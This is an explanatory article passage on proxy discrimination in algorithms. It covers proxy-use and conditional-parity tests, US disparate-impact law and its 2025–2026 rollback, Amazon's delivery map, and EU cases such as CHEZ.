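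Under Datta and colleagues' definition, proxy use counts as discrimination only if a human judge finds it inappropriate, so the numbers can only be used to find the step that needs judging. The judge may excuse a use that serves a business necessity. Using location to show people nearby restaurants is easy to excuse, but the job site would have to explain what its check is for.

The association measure considers how well the input and the group predict each other, so that an input is not flagged merely for being detailed. If each of the city's 100,000 residents had a separate address, an address would identify a person's group perfectly, but the group would reveal very little about the address, and the association would be only 0.05. The yes-or-no check scores higher because it extracts only the part of the address related to group membership.

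Datta and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicted which Americans earned more than $50,000, as a bank might do to approve loans. They had removed sex from the data, but the model's first step used relationship status, which could be "husband" or "wife", among other values. On a Japanese credit data set, the method flagged joblessness, which was related to sex, though a lender might defend using it as relevant to repayment.

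The test can also detect deliberate concealment, which a comparison of outcomes cannot. In one example, a bank favours white ZIP codes but also offers loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and will probably refuse. Approval rates may then be equal for Black and white applicants, even though the program contains a step that sorts them by a proxy for race.

But the test requires the program's code, data on the protected attribute and a firm that does not try to defeat it. It can also miss weak proxies that are powerful only when combined, and a recommender's embeddings often carry information about protected attributes in this way. Datta and colleagues' software handled decision trees and similar models, and they left deep learning for later work.

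### Parity among comparable people

A third approach, conditional parity, needs neither the code nor a causal graph. It requires that members of different groups have the same chance of each result if they are alike in every factor that someone has accepted as legitimate. The Berkeley comparison within departments was an example.

For the restaurant search, location is a legitimate factor. People standing on the same corner should get the same restaurants whatever their race, and if they do, the search does not count as discriminatory. For the job site, the answer depends on which factors are treated as legitimate, as when everyone in the invented city is equally qualified and the site hides a good job from the segregated neighbourhood.

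| People compared | Members of A who see the job | Others who see it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with the same qualifications | 47% | 94% |
| Same qualifications, inside the neighbourhood | 0% | 0% |
| Same qualifications, outside it | 100% | 100% |

If qualifications are the only legitimate factor, the site fails badly. If neighbourhood is also legitimate, the site passes, but so would any other rule that treated everyone in a district alike, however harshly. Commuting time is easier to defend than district because it applies equally to people on either side of a boundary.

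Conditional parity requires data on the protected attribute and on every legitimate factor. Each added factor leaves fewer people to compare. A factor that looks legitimate may also result from discrimination. For example, residents of the district could have less work experience because employers had long refused to hire them.

### Redlining and American law

Redlining is the practice of denying or limiting financial services in particular neighbourhoods. The name comes from 1930s maps on which a federal agency marked in red the areas it considered risky for mortgages, often because Black people lived there. A lender that followed such a map could refuse everyone in a marked area without asking any applicant's race. Pitoura and colleagues note that redlining is now illegal in the United States.

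American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of a protected attribute, which includes deliberately using an address as a substitute for race. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that applies to everyone disproportionately harms one group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where an employer excluded many Black applicants by requiring a high school diploma for jobs that did not need one.

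A disparate-impact case requires more than a statistical gap, such as a selection rate below 80 per cent of another group's. Under the approach that the US housing department, HUD, has used, the plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes the gap. The defendant can then show that the practice serves a legitimate interest, but the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory way to serve it. A restaurant search could easily justify using distance, since no ranking that ignores it would serve users as well. A job site would struggle to justify excluding a whole district if it could rank jobs by commuting time.

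### Amazon's delivery map

In April 2016, Bloomberg journalists mapped where Amazon offered free same-day delivery to members of Prime, its subscription service. In Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in a covered area. In Boston, the service covered the areas around Roxbury, a largely Black district, but not Roxbury itself.

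Amazon said that demographics played no role. It said it had considered how many Prime members lived in an area, how close its warehouses were, and whether its delivery partners could serve the area. After the criticism, it extended the service to Roxbury and other excluded districts.

Under the causal test, distance from a warehouse could justify part of the pattern, but it poorly explains a gap in the middle of the served area. The number of Prime members is a plausible business reason but a more contentious one, because it is related to income, and income is related to race. Low membership can also perpetuate itself, since Prime is worth less to people who can't get same-day delivery. The proxy-use test would require Amazon's code. Outsiders could compare districts with similar membership and distances only if they had Amazon's membership data.

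Even a proven racial disparity might not have been illegal. The federal law on public accommodations covers places such as hotels and restaurants but not shops in general, and the older law guaranteeing equal rights to make contracts applies only to intentional discrimination. In December 2024, the attorney general of Washington, D.C., sued Amazon for excluding two mostly Black ZIP codes from its fastest deliveries. The suit claimed that Amazon had misled subscribers there, who still paid full price. Amazon said it had excluded the areas to protect its drivers.

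### American rules since April 2025

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and required agencies to review their rules. An executive order can't repeal a statute or overturn a Supreme Court decision, so its effect varies by field.

The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. HUD had written a test for such claims in 2013, replaced it in 2020 with a version that a court blocked, and restored the original in 2023. HUD (2026) proposed in January to delete the test and leave the matter to the courts. It argues that the rule no longer reflects the case law and that, since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute. The proposal would leave the 2015 ruling in place, so people could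 still sue. In a law firm note, *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, Kelly (2026) therefore advises housing providers to keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) went further in credit. It removed disparate impact from its Equal Credit Opportunity Act rule, where it had been since 1977, and declared that the Act does not allow disparate impact claims. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026.

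The National Fair Housing Alliance and others have sued, but Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal news site, reports that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. The two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027. According to the site, the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, and the government may well win because the Act lacks the wording on which courts have usually based disparate-impact claims.

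Other departments have followed the order. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Transportation Department removed it from part of its civil rights rules in June 2026, and the Education Department removed it from its own in July. In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, so agencies can stop enforcing it but can't abolish it.

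States can still apply their own laws. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general announced that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare, as NFHA (2026) reports. A platform that uses location to rank loan offers may therefore face different rules in different states.

### European law

EU law similarly distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Its racial equality directive covers goods and services offered to the public as well as jobs, so it would cover a delivery map like Amazon's.

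The leading case on location is *CHEZ* (2015). CHEZ, an electricity company in Bulgaria, normally mounted its meters about 1.7 metres above the ground. In a mostly Roma district of Dupnitsa, it put them six or seven metres up, where customers could not read them, and said this was to prevent tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, a shopkeeper in the district, complained of ethnic discrimination although she was not Roma.

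The EU's Court of Justice held that the law protected her too, because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. The practice would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents. The court left the Bulgarian judges to decide whether it had, but pointed to evidence that it had. CHEZ used high meters only in districts known to be mostly Roma, had attributed the tampering mainly to Roma, and applied the practice to every household there, whether or not anyone had tampered with its meter.

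Even without such a motive, the practice would be indirect discrimination unless it was an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but the Bulgarian court had to consider whether a less humiliating measure would work. A job site that hid jobs from a whole district because some residents had been unreliable employees would have much the same problem as CHEZ.

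Data protection law may restrict proxies even if nobody is disadvantaged. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bans the use of data revealing ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and some other traits, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In 2022, the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required certain officials to publish their partner's name online. It ruled that the name was protected data because a reader could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it.

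The court did not say whether a home address is protected in the same way. A partner's name can reveal their sex almost with certainty, while an address usually only changes the probability that a person belongs to an ethnic group. If any change in probability were enough, nearly all location data would need the stricter protection, including the location used in a restaurant search. The regulation's list of special categories also omits sex and age, so the ruling offers little protection against a platform steering job ads by sex.

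Equality law covers such ads, and the Dutch and French decisions of 2025 on Facebook's job ads show that a case need not depend on the platform's intent. The Dutch institute faulted Meta for failing to monitor and adjust its algorithm. The French watchdog classified the system as indirect discrimination. Neither decision is binding like a court judgment, which limits their effect on a company that rejects them.

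### Liability without intent

The main argument for liability without intent is that a neutral rule can exclude people as effectively as an openly racist one. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, defends HUD's rule as a tool against policies that only appear neutral. Intent is also hard to prove, and a system that learns from clicks may hide jobs from a district without anyone deciding that it should. If the law required intent, much of the skew researchers have found in ad delivery would be lawful even where a platform could easily reduce it.

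The plaintiffs in the credit case also argue that the new rule will make it easier for lenders to market loans mainly in white neighbourhoods, leaving minority communities to high-cost lenders (Good Morning America, *Fair housing groups file lawsuit*).

Opponents object that equality before the law means equal opportunity, not equal outcomes. The executive order says that disparate-impact liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption of discrimination" wherever outcomes differ. In a segregated country, almost any use of location produces different outcomes for different groups, so a firm could be sued over a rule that nobody meant to be harmful.

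Liability for outcomes can also push organisations to consider race more. The city of New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam for 118 firefighters because too few minority candidates had qualified. Some of the other candidates sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in their favour in 2009. A platform that feared liability might likewise adjust its results by race until the gap disappeared, even if discrimination hadn't caused the gap.

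This is a stronger objection than the supposed presumption. HUD acknowledges in its own proposal that under the existing rule a practice may be lawful if the defendant can justify it, and that courts can throw out claims based on a gap alone. But a legal defence costs money even when it succeeds, and a cautious firm may settle or drop a useful feature to avoid that cost. How well liability without intent works therefore depends on how readily courts accept good justifications, such as distance, and how closely they examine weak ones.
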